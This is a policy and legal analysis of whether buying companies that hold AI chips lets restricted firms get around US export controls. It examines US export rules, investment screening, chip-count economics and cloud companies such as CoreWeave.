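# Corporate Acquisitions as a Loophole in Compute Governance

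## Compute controls and the argument that acquisitions evade them

Compute governance means steering AI development through the hardware it needs. "Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and at the frontier almost all of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China. The restrictions mainly cover chips that are sold or shipped, so a firm that isn't allowed to buy them might try to buy a company that already has them. Such a purchase falls partly under foreign investment screening, a separate field of law with its own officials and tests, so any loophole would be a gap between export controls and investment screening.

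### Why governments control chips

A developer trains a model by performing a very large computation on data. This produces a set of learned numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Training needs far more hardware than running the model does. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) to train, and only a few to run. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so even 10,000 would cost hundreds of millions.

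*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for controlling chips on several properties that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack. Large clusters are hard to hide because of their size. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not including cooling. Chips are also quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Finally, they come from a concentrated supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

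The remaining property, excludability, matters most for acquisitions. Anyone using a chip must either possess it or rent time on it from its holder, who can generally exclude everyone else. Sastry and colleagues count this in favor of control, since a government that keeps chips away from a firm also keeps the firm from computing with them. But when the holder is a company, the power to exclude passes in practice to whoever gains control of the company.

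Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States received 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022, and China received about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### What an export license does

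An export license permits a particular transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which items need one, and it uses performance thresholds for AI chips. One of its measures, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000.

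The exporter, or a re-exporter in a third country, applies for the license. BIS then typically considers who the parties are and whether someone might divert the chips to China or use them for advanced AI or military purposes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). BIS has refused licenses for China by default, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. One exception is Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip that President Trump cleared for export, as reported in The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. BIS also applies the Entity List, which names organizations that exporters need a license to supply, and it usually refuses those licenses.

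These rules still apply to a chip after it has left the United States. Shipping it from one foreign country to another can require a new license, as can an "in-country transfer," a change in the end use or end user within a single foreign country. Greenberg Traurig adds that a data center operator breaks US law by knowingly buying chips exported without the proper license, even if the operator is not American and the chips are already abroad.

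Legal authority over exported chips does not give a government physical control of them, though. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the exporting government cannot take a chip back or govern its use once it has left. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) similarly criticizes export controls for relying on somebody being able to verify the end use and end user after the sale, while providing no means of doing so.

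### What investment screening does

In investment screening, a government reviews a foreign purchase of a domestic business, or of a stake in one, and considers whether the new owner would endanger national security. It can then allow the deal, attach binding conditions (a mitigation agreement), or prohibit it. In the US, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews and can recommend that the President block a deal. Countries differ in which industries they cover, how small a stake they review, and whether the parties must report a deal at all.

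The two kinds of law also differ in where they apply, and much of the loophole argument depends on this. US export rules can apply to an American-designed chip in a Southeast Asian data center, while investment screening generally covers only businesses with some presence in the screening country. When a Chinese firm buys a Southeast Asian cloud company, the US government may therefore have authority over the chips but not over the sale. The local government may have authority over the sale but not over the chips.

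### Acquisition and its neighbors

"Acquisition" here means buying control of a company that already holds chips, cloud capacity or model weights. The buyer takes over the company's shares, while the chips stay where they are and formally still belong to the same company. Four other routes to compute are easily confused with this one.

A company that rents compute gets only computing time, while the chips and the provider keep their existing owners. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a study of how Chinese AI labs obtain restricted hardware, cites press reports that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese companies under US sanctions, used Nvidia's A100 chips through a cloud provider called AI-Galaxy. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has rented capacity in Malaysia while also building abroad, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. A provider can see how much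 compute each customer uses and cut it off at any time, a risk that a company avoids by owning the provider. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would redefine "exports" to include remote access, and BIS (2026) has issued a rule against getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

Smugglers move the chips themselves, in violation of the license rules. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers its findings an undercount.

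Of the related methods, buying through a subsidiary is the easiest to mistake for an acquisition. The restricted firm already controls a company that is not on the Entity List, and that company places a new order for chips. *Whack-a-Chip* includes this among the options open to listed firms. It differs from an acquisition in the order of events. The subsidiary belongs to the restricted firm when it buys the chips, so a careful seller could in principle find the connection. The target of an acquisition bought its chips earlier, under another owner, and may have answered all of the seller's questions truthfully.

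A firm that builds a new data center abroad owns it fully but still has to order chips, which triggers the license requirement. Acquiring a company that already has chips avoids that order.

In practice the routes overlap. Once the deal closes, the target is a subsidiary and would order any more chips as one. The new parent's engineers will also probably work from China and use the machines over a network, which makes the arrangement much like renting.

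### The argument in five premises

The argument that acquisitions are a loophole has five premises:

1. Chip controls attach to the sale or movement of chips, and not to the ownership of the company that holds them.
2. No other law reliably reviews the change of owner.
3. The company bought would hold enough compute, or good enough model weights, to matter.
4. The buyer could use them before a government undid the deal.
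5. Buying is more attractive than renting, smuggling, buying through a subsidiary or building.

If all five premises are true, a restricted firm can get through a takeover what it cannot order directly, and it has a reason to try. If either of the two premises about law is false, a government has a chance to stop the purchase. If the target holds too little of value, or the buyer has too little time to use it, the gap is real but does little damage. If buying a company is unattractive, the gap goes unused, at least until enforcement makes the other routes harder. Whether each premise holds also depends on the country, so a takeover that would be hopeless in one could be routine in another.

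Suppose a Chinese AI developer on the Entity List wants to train a frontier model. A cloud company in a third country lawfully bought 12,000 high-end chips and now rents them to banks and universities. The developer buys all the company's shares and appoints a new board, while the chips stay installed and connected.

Premise 1 concerns the moment when the shares change hands. The cloud company still holds the chips, so perhaps nothing has happened that export law recognizes. But the end user may have changed, either at the signing or when the developer's engineers log in. The Next Web reports that BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods, which is the intuition behind the premise. The main reason to doubt it is the BIS rule of November 2026, which depends on where a data center customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and also covers later changes of use, according to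 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Premise 2 concerns the third country's government, which may have no screening law, or one that covers power stations and ports but not cloud companies. Even with a suitable law, it may never hear of the deal.

Premise 3 depends on the target's chip inventory. Twelve thousand chips is close to the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, and some of them may be old or tied up in contracts with the banks. It is also uncertain how many such companies there are to buy. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. If the target also holds a strong model, the buyer would need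 far fewer chips, because it could run that model instead of training one.

Premise 4 depends on how much time the developer has after the deal closes. If the third country's government, perhaps under American pressure, orders the developer to sell the company, a training run that needs months may not have finished. Copying a model is much faster, because the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett argues that once a model exists, it could be infeasible to prove to other states that nobody has kept a copy. A forced sale would therefore return the company and its chips, but not necessarily everything the developer took from them.

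Premise 5 applies earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to buy the company. The developer could have rented the same 12,000 chips from that company without paying for the buildings or attracting the publicity of a takeover.

### What writers on evasion have covered

Research on compute governance leaves acquisitions out of its main lists of ways to evade controls. Sastry and colleagues name three short-term routes: chip smuggling, the use of chips that fall below the control thresholds, and cloud access. Over a longer period, they expect restricted actors to use larger numbers of weaker chips and build a supply chain free of American involvement. They also note that scrutiny of large training runs adds to the incentive to find more efficient algorithms. They do not discuss buying a company that owns chips. *Whack-a-Chip* covers stockpiling, illegal purchase, unlisted subsidiaries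 and renting.

Proposals for future agreements have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI treaties. One of their headings is "preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition," by which they mean the acquisition of chips. It includes export controls, production caps, factory inspections, a registry of chip locations, financial intelligence and several other measures. None of the categories covers the sale of a company that owns chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say they assess only technical feasibility and leave legal and commercial frictions aside, which partly explains the omission in their own analysis.

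The omission matters because the usual remedies suit a different problem. Barnett worries about smuggling because smuggled chips may drop out of the records governments could otherwise use to find them. After an acquisition, the records still show where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of AI chips. If a sale of shares does not count as a transfer, the registry would still give each chip's correct location but would not show that control of it had changed. Ansari describes "know your customer" checks as including a customer's beneficial ownership, meaning the people who really own it, which could expose a restricted firm that rents through a front. But a firm that buys the cloud provider controls the staff who carry out the checks.

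A few sources come closer to the argument that acquisitions evade compute controls. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask whether American AI companies' foreign subsidiaries and contractors would hinder a US government that wanted to shut down dangerous development. C4ADS treats opaque corporate ownership as a separate pathway for evading controls, using the Singapore chip importer Megaspeed as its case, but the problem there is finding out who is behind a company, not what happens when it is sold. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, came closer still. It required companies that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, and that wording was broad enough to cover a cluster obtained through a takeover.

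These writers say little about acquisitions, possibly because they saw corporate takeovers as a matter for investment screening. The question may also have seemed of little practical importance while a restricted firm could rent chips abroad and no rule clearly prohibited it.

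## What the buyer of a compute company obtains

The third premise of the loophole argument is that the acquired company would hold enough compute to matter. For hardware, this depends on who owns the chips in the data center, which often isn't the company for sale. A compute company may own data centers, own chips, lease chips, or have chips on order. Only a company that owns its chips can give a buyer much of what export controls withhold, and even then lenders and customers have claims on those chips.

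A buyer can purchase a company's assets or its shares. In an asset purchase, the buyer selects items such as land, servers and contracts, and the other party to each contract has to consent to its transfer. In a share purchase, the buyer gets the company with everything it owns and owes. The company's contracts generally stay in force unless they contain a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party certain rights when the company's owner changes. Many buyers of data center businesses choose shares for simplicity, according to the legal guide *Buying and selling AI data center developers and assets*. A buyer hoping to avoid export controls has another reason to buy shares, since a direct sale of servers is plainly a transfer of chips.

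### How many chips are enough

US export rules include a threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance), which corresponds to about 760 Nvidia H100s. Each H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and the chips average 40 percent of their maximum speed, because they spend some time waiting for data and for each other. One H100 then performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, the 760 chips perform 2.3 × 10^24, and 100,000 chips perform 3.1 × 10^26.

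The table below compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for real training runs. The last column assumes $50,000 per chip, including the building and power equipment. This is based on the largest data center Epoch AI knows of, the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, which cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Amazon designs its own chips, so a company that buys from Nvidia would probably pay more.

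| H100s | TPP | Operations in 90 days | Model with a similar training run | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 12 million | 2.3 × 10^24 | Far below recent frontier models | $38 million |
| 12,000 | 190 million | 3.7 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $600 million |
| 50,000 | 790 million | 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 | $2.5 billion |
| 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^26 | Between Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 | $5 billion |
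| 163,000 | 2.6 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | $8 billion |

Grok 4's training run is the largest that Epoch AI has estimated. A cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold would need about 53 years to match it. The imaginary cloud company described earlier, with 12,000 chips, could match the training compute of two 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 90 days and Claude Opus 4 in a year.

These comparisons are rough, and most corrections would make the buyer's task harder. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 also dates from 2025, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year of that growth, a run would use 2.5 × 10^27 operations, which would take about 800,000 H100s running for 90 days. Runs above 10^26 operations are also no longer rare. The first was Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected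 around 30 by the start of 2027. A developer also needs compute for experiments before the final run. In 2024 these took up most of OpenAI's research and development compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

However, a leading model does not always need a record-breaking training run. The publication Transformer reported that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

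### Data center landlords

A data center landlord provides land, buildings, power and cooling, and its tenants usually bring their own machines. Aligned Data Centers, a very large landlord based in Dallas, builds and operates sites for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies), neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI) and other businesses, according to RTTNews' *AIP, MGX, BlackRock's GIP Consortium To Acquire Aligned Data Centers*.

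In July 2026 the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners completed their joint purchase of all of Aligned's shares, in a deal that valued the company at about $40 billion including debt. Microsoft and Nvidia are among AIP's founders, and its main financial backers include the Kuwait Investment Authority and the Singaporean state investor Temasek, according to the law firm Kirkland (2025).

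The consortium obtained 51 campuses with more than 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). If tenants filled all of it as densely as New Carlisle, it would hold the equivalent of about 4 million H100s. But the tenants, not the consortium, would own all or nearly all of those chips, and tenants typically sign leases of 10 to 15 years.

A new landlord can't run a training job on a tenant's machines. It could cut off the power or let someone into the building, and *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists foreign investors among the security risks to data centers. But sabotage and espionage wouldn't give the landlord compute it could use.

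The landlord could also install its own chips in an empty hall, but buying them would again be subject to the license requirement. Buyers in these deals pay mainly for power. *Buying and selling AI data center developers and assets* identifies a secure electricity supply as the most important factor in the price. A developer short of chips could therefore spend $40 billion and still be short of them. The purchase would make more sense for a developer that already had a supply of hardware but nowhere to run it.

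This limits what one can infer from the boom in data center mergers. The same guide puts their value at a record $61 billion in 2025, with more than 100 deals in the first eleven months. But the largest completed deals it lists are mostly for landlords, such as the $16.1 billion purchase of AirTrunk, which operates in Asia and the Pacific. Warner (2026), in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific*, reported that AIP and the Australian investor IFM were in exclusive talks in September 2026 to buy Stack Infrastructure's sites in Australia, Japan and Malaysia for as much as $25 billion. Totals like these mostly measure the trade in buildings and grid connections, so one can learn little from them about how often AI chips change owners.

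### Cloud companies that own their chips

CoreWeave, an American company and the largest neocloud, has a balance sheet that is almost the opposite of Aligned's. It leases all its data centers and owns most of the equipment inside, including GPUs, all from Nvidia. At the end of 2025 it operated 43 sites with more than 850 megawatts of active power, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

CoreWeave's electrical power gives a rough idea of its chip holdings. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing power to electricity, 850 megawatts would support the equivalent of about 540,000 H100s. At the ratio Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's compute, it would support about 780,000. Epoch AI also thinks CoreWeave probably owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025, when xAI had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s. Even 540,000 H100s would be enough to match Grok 4's training compute in 27 days, if the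 owner could use every chip on one training run.

CoreWeave's chips are spread across many sites, which makes it harder to train one model on all of them. An average site draws about 20 megawatts, enough for perhaps 13,000 to 18,000 H100s. Some sites are much larger, and CoreWeave says many can grow to hundreds of megawatts. A 200-megawatt site could hold roughly the number of chips needed to match Grok 4 in 90 days.

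Buying CoreWeave would cost around twice as much per H100 equivalent as building at New Carlisle. CoreWeave had about 526 million shares at the end of January 2026 and sold new ones that month at $87.20 each, which values the shares at about $46 billion. Adding its $21.6 billion of debt brings the price of the whole company to about $67 billion before subtracting its cash, or between $86,000 and $125,000 per H100 equivalent. Part of the difference presumably reflects long customer contracts, which are valuable to an ordinary investor but would get in the way of a buyer who wants to use the chips.

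A buyer would first need the founders' agreement. They hold all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and account for about 72 percent of the votes, based on the January share count. These shares generally convert to one-vote shares when sold, so buying out one founder would not transfer that founder's voting power.

**Lenders.** CoreWeave's debt had reached $25.1 billion by March 2026. For most of its borrowing, CoreWeave takes a loan to buy GPUs for a particular customer, and the lender takes both the GPUs and the customer's contract as security, according to Lockwood's notes on the company. A quarterly filing by CoreWeave (2026) describes an $8.5 billion loan facility from March 2026 in which the borrower is a subsidiary and the lenders have first claim on nearly all the subsidiary's assets and on its shares. A change in control, as the credit agreement defines it, triggers repayment.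 The agreement also restricts the subsidiary's asset sales, mergers, and certain transactions with affiliates. After a takeover, the buyer's AI laboratory would probably be an affiliate, so renting the chips to it might need the lenders' consent.

A rich enough buyer could repay the loan, which the agreement allows at any time. The lenders' claims therefore raise the price of a takeover without necessarily preventing it. Lenders can also foreclose after a default, which gives chips another way to change hands. In May 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $3.1 billion loan of this type that investors can trade among themselves, according to Kirkland (2026). The firms with a claim on the hardware may therefore change while CoreWeave's shareholders stay the same.

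**Customers.** More than 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 came from "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for reserved capacity whether they use it or not. These contracts last about five years on average, so most of the chips would already be promised to customers when a new owner took over. Customers also pay part of the price in advance, and CoreWeave increasingly depends on this money. It received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter of 2026 and expects $9 billion in prepayments (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

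The new owner could break the customers' contracts and take the chips for itself. The customers would stop paying and sue, the company would default on its loans, and the lenders would move to foreclose. That prospect would deter any buyer who wants to make money. It may not deter a state-backed buyer who wanted the chips for 90 days and was willing to lose the company afterwards. Damages and foreclosure protect the value of the investment, but they may come too late to stop a training run.

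Suppliers and landlords may be able to act faster. CoreWeave's suppliers sell to it through individual purchase orders and have no obligation to accept new ones. Equipment makers had also financed $4.7 billion of its hardware as of March 2026, so some suppliers are creditors too. Chips and network parts fail, and a buyer cut off from replacements and software support would gradually lose capacity. CoreWeave also warns that a data center's owner might end its contract or shut the site down. A hostile buyer would have to keep Nvidia and several landlords cooperative, or at least unaware of what it was doing, until the run finished.

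Smaller cloud companies may be more realistic targets. Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among the major ones and counts at least dozens more. It estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's compute, although the hyperscalers own much of the rest. At CoreWeave's price per chip, a company with 12,000 H100s would cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. One with 163,000, enough to match Grok 4 in 90 days, would cost between $14 billion and $20 billion.

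The larger deal would be among the biggest data center acquisitions ever made, and every government would hear of it. The smaller one could pass as routine in a market with more than 100 deals a year, but it would leave its buyer well short of the frontier. Buying several small companies would help with experiments and with serving models to users, but it would not easily produce one large training cluster, for the same reason that CoreWeave's total overstates what it can devote to a single run.

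### Resellers and other firms that lease

A reseller that leases its chips owns only the right to use them for a limited time and under certain conditions. Some of the biggest AI companies also use far more chips than they own. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Both own very little hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Apart from model weights and staff, a buyer of either company would get mostly contracts.

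Whether those contracts survive the acquisition depends on their wording. In a share purchase, the reseller remains the same legal entity, so by default its lease continues and the new parent benefits from it. A change-of-control clause may allow the chip owner to end the lease. Like any provider, the chip owner can also cut off the reseller's access to the chips, which a lender or a disappointed customer cannot do.

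The chip owner first has to know that its tenant has a new parent company. CoreWeave describes a proposed US rule that would require cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity and beneficial ownership of foreign customers. A check made only at sign-up would miss a takeover a year later, so the rule would help here only if providers had to repeat the check.

A reseller also has obligations to its own customers. To use the leased chips itself, the buyer would have to push those customers out while keeping the chip owner satisfied. Because the reseller never bought the chips, its shares may cost far less than those of a cloud company with the same capacity, which makes it an attractive target. But a buyer whose access the chip owner can cut off at any moment has gained little over an ordinary renter, except perhaps a lease in a reputable company's name.

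### Firms with orders or reservations

A firm that holds only chip orders is the weakest target. Its buyer gets a place in the supplier's queue and perhaps some deposits. The supplier still has to deliver the chips, and by then the customer has a new parent company, so the delivery is an ordinary export that may need a license. As with leases, a provider of reserved cloud capacity can refuse to serve the new owner.

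A cloud company that owns chips is worth less to a restricted buyer than to an ordinary investor. CoreWeave had contracts for 3.1 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, but only about 27 percent of that was active. Either buyer would pay for the expected growth, but the restricted buyer might never receive the chips to fill the remaining sites.

The installed chips' share of total AI computing power would meanwhile shrink quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continued for two years after a takeover, quarterly sales would be about six times as large as when the deal closed, while the acquired fleet would be no bigger.

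## When a change of owner counts under US export controls

US export controls require a license for three kinds of event: exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Selling the shares of a company that owns chips is clearly not an export or a reexport, and it probably isn't an in-country transfer either. The first premise of the loophole argument is that chip controls apply to the sale or movement of chips, not to the ownership of the company that holds them. This is therefore mostly right about the day a takeover closes, but much weaker afterward. Since November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States has needed a license to start providing a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, including one that has just bought the data center.

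### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

An export takes an item out of the United States. BIS has long treated sending hardware or software abroad, or offering software for download there, as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another, according to Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025). For example, a firm that ships a server from Malaysia to Indonesia is reexporting it. If the firm instead sells the server to another firm within Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer.

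BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers more than the example of a sale suggests. A change in end use or end user is enough, as long as the item stays in the same foreign country. The item doesn't have to move, so a takeover could in principle qualify. But after a share purchase, the data center operator is still the same legal entity, with the same chips and, at first, the same customers, so on an ordinary reading neither the end user nor the end use has changed. The definition does not refer to shares, owners or parent companies.

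BIS's older *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) supports the same reading (the EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, which contain all these rules). In it, BIS explained that "transfer" merely meant a conveyance of items, and someone who sells a company's shares conveys the shares, not the company's chips. The current definition dates from 2016 and no longer contains the word "conveyance," which makes it somewhat easier to argue that a transfer can happen while the chips stay where they are.

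BIS's *Website Notice on Transfers of Licenses* (2009) also addresses mergers, but for exporters whose ownership changes while they hold a license. The license may have to change if the licensee no longer exists or has stopped exporting, and a licensee that will cease to exist in a merger must request the transfer beforehand. BIS was concerned with whether the legal entity survived, and the notice does not cover goods already abroad. If BIS applied the same reasoning to chips, a share purchase would leave the end user unchanged. A merger that dissolved the operator into its buyer would give the chips a new end user, and so would need a license wherever the rules require one for that buyer. A well-advised buyer would avoid that requirement by keeping the operator as a subsidiary.

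BIS treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate parties, which has a drawback for the buyer. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2009) proposed a license exception that would let an approved parent company exchange controlled items with companies it wholly owned or "controlled in fact," for internal use. A company would need this exception only if moving items within a corporate group can count as an export, reexport or transfer. So a Chinese parent does not become the end user of the chips just by owning the company that holds them, but it probably would if the subsidiary handed the machines over.

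Until November 2026 the parent had little reason to ask for the machines, because it could use them over a network. According to the Wiley alert, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese firm could therefore argue that neither buying a foreign operator's shares nor logging in to its computers afterwards was a transfer, and the loophole argument was strongest in those years.

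However, the chips remained subject to US law after a takeover. BIS wrote in 2008 that its jurisdiction follows the item, so a new owner would still have needed a license to ship the servers to China.

### The headquarters test

The October 2022 controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, so Chinese companies could order them for subsidiaries in other countries. BIS responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 17, 2023, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with data centers abroad, which the rule covers.

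The word "ultimate" means that a buyer cannot hide behind an intermediate company. If a firm in Shenzhen owns a Cayman Islands holding company that owns an operator in Malaysia, the operator's ultimate parent is the firm in Shenzhen.

A supplier has to apply the headquarters test when it supplies the chips. If the operator had a Malaysian parent at that time, the supplier needed no license under that test, and a Chinese takeover two years later does not make the sale illegal. Any order after the takeover needs a license, so the Chinese buyer can keep the chips it acquired but cannot freely replace them or add more.

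The best argument that a takeover is itself an in-country transfer also comes from the headquarters test. BIS already treats a Malaysian operator with a Chinese parent as a different sort of customer from one with a Malaysian parent, so it could argue that a change of parent is a change of end user. But the definition requires a change in the end user, and the operator could reply that it is the same user with a new shareholder. It could add that companies had no fair warning from the wording that they might face penalties under the stricter reading. BIS could remove much of the doubt by publishing an interpretation.

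### The confusion between May 2025 and May 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, along with a control on model weights that BIS has since rescinded. It also moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the regulations to section 742.6, which contained the new worldwide requirement. The test for somewhat weaker chips stayed in section 744.23.

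In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This gave exporters reason to wonder whether the headquarters test still applied, at least to the chips that BIS had moved. If the test no longer applied, the result would have been odd, because a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad would have needed a license for the weaker chips but not for the best ones.

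On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent was still in effect everywhere outside the United States, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. The policy of non-enforcement applied only to sales to other companies. In *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also reads the guidance to mean that BIS had never suspended the requirement.

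NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department had created the gap in May 2025 and left it open for a year, and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. On BIS's account, anyone who supplied the most powerful chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad during that year without a license or a valid exception broke a rule then in force.

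BIS nevertheless says that, "until further notice," the guidance does not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips if their activities are otherwise consistent with the export regulations. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), takes this to include data centers that may have received chips without a valid license.

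The concession would not protect the buyer of a data center for long. BIS can withdraw it at any time, and it only limits the effect of the May guidance, so operators must still comply with later rules. But it is evidence of how BIS behaves when it learns that Chinese-owned data centers are already running the hardware, because in May 2026 BIS chose not to make them switch the hardware off.

An acquired operator may not need the concession anyway. Section 764.2(e) of the regulations bans knowingly buying illegally exported chips, and BIS has explained that even servicing such chips can be a violation, so a company with smuggled chips has a lasting problem. But if the operator bought its chips lawfully before the takeover, there is no past violation, and the ban doesn't apply to those chips unless the new owner commits a violation of its own.

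### The rule of November 2026

BIS changed its approach to remote computing with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still revise it. BIS said in its press release that the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment.

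The main provision, section 744.24, depends on who receives the computing rather than on who receives the chips, as the headquarters test does. A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides significant computing "to or for" a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as aimed at sales to third-party data centers, which suggests that BIS mainly had renting in mind. But "to or for" is broad enough to cover a data center that computes for its own parent.

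"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The imaginary cloud company's 12,000 H100s are about sixteen times that amount. Its new owner could try to stay below the limit by using only 750 chips at each of sixteen sites, but the rule has a provision against this. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centers count as one, and data centers are linked if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that work together on a single training run would almost certainly count as linked, but sites that run separate experiments or serve finished models to users might not. Splitting the chips across sites could therefore still help a developer, but not with training a frontier model.

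The supplier must have "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. The export regulations count awareness that such use is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Under the new rule, exporters and data centers must also investigate their customers, including whether persons in China or another listed country directly or indirectly own or control them.

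A company can have the required knowledge without understanding the law. LexBlog describes a BIS case against Exyte China, whose local suppliers passed 884 items worth about $2.85 million, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to a factory of SMIC, a chipmaker on the Entity List. BIS accepted that Exyte China did not realize these deliveries within China needed a license, but noted that it knew SMIC was the end user. Similarly, a supplier would have trouble pleading ignorance if it shipped chips to an operator after hearing that a Chinese AI developer had agreed to buy the operator. If the supplier shipped the chips a year before anyone thought of the takeover, its sale remains lawful.

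**Later changes of use.** BIS also requires a license if a data center begins to provide significant computing to a Chinese company after the original export. Otherwise, a buyer could avoid the license requirement by waiting until the chips had arrived. In effect, BIS treats the new service as an in-country transfer, even though the chips do not move. The owner or operator of the data center, or any other party making the transfer, must obtain the license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original transaction.

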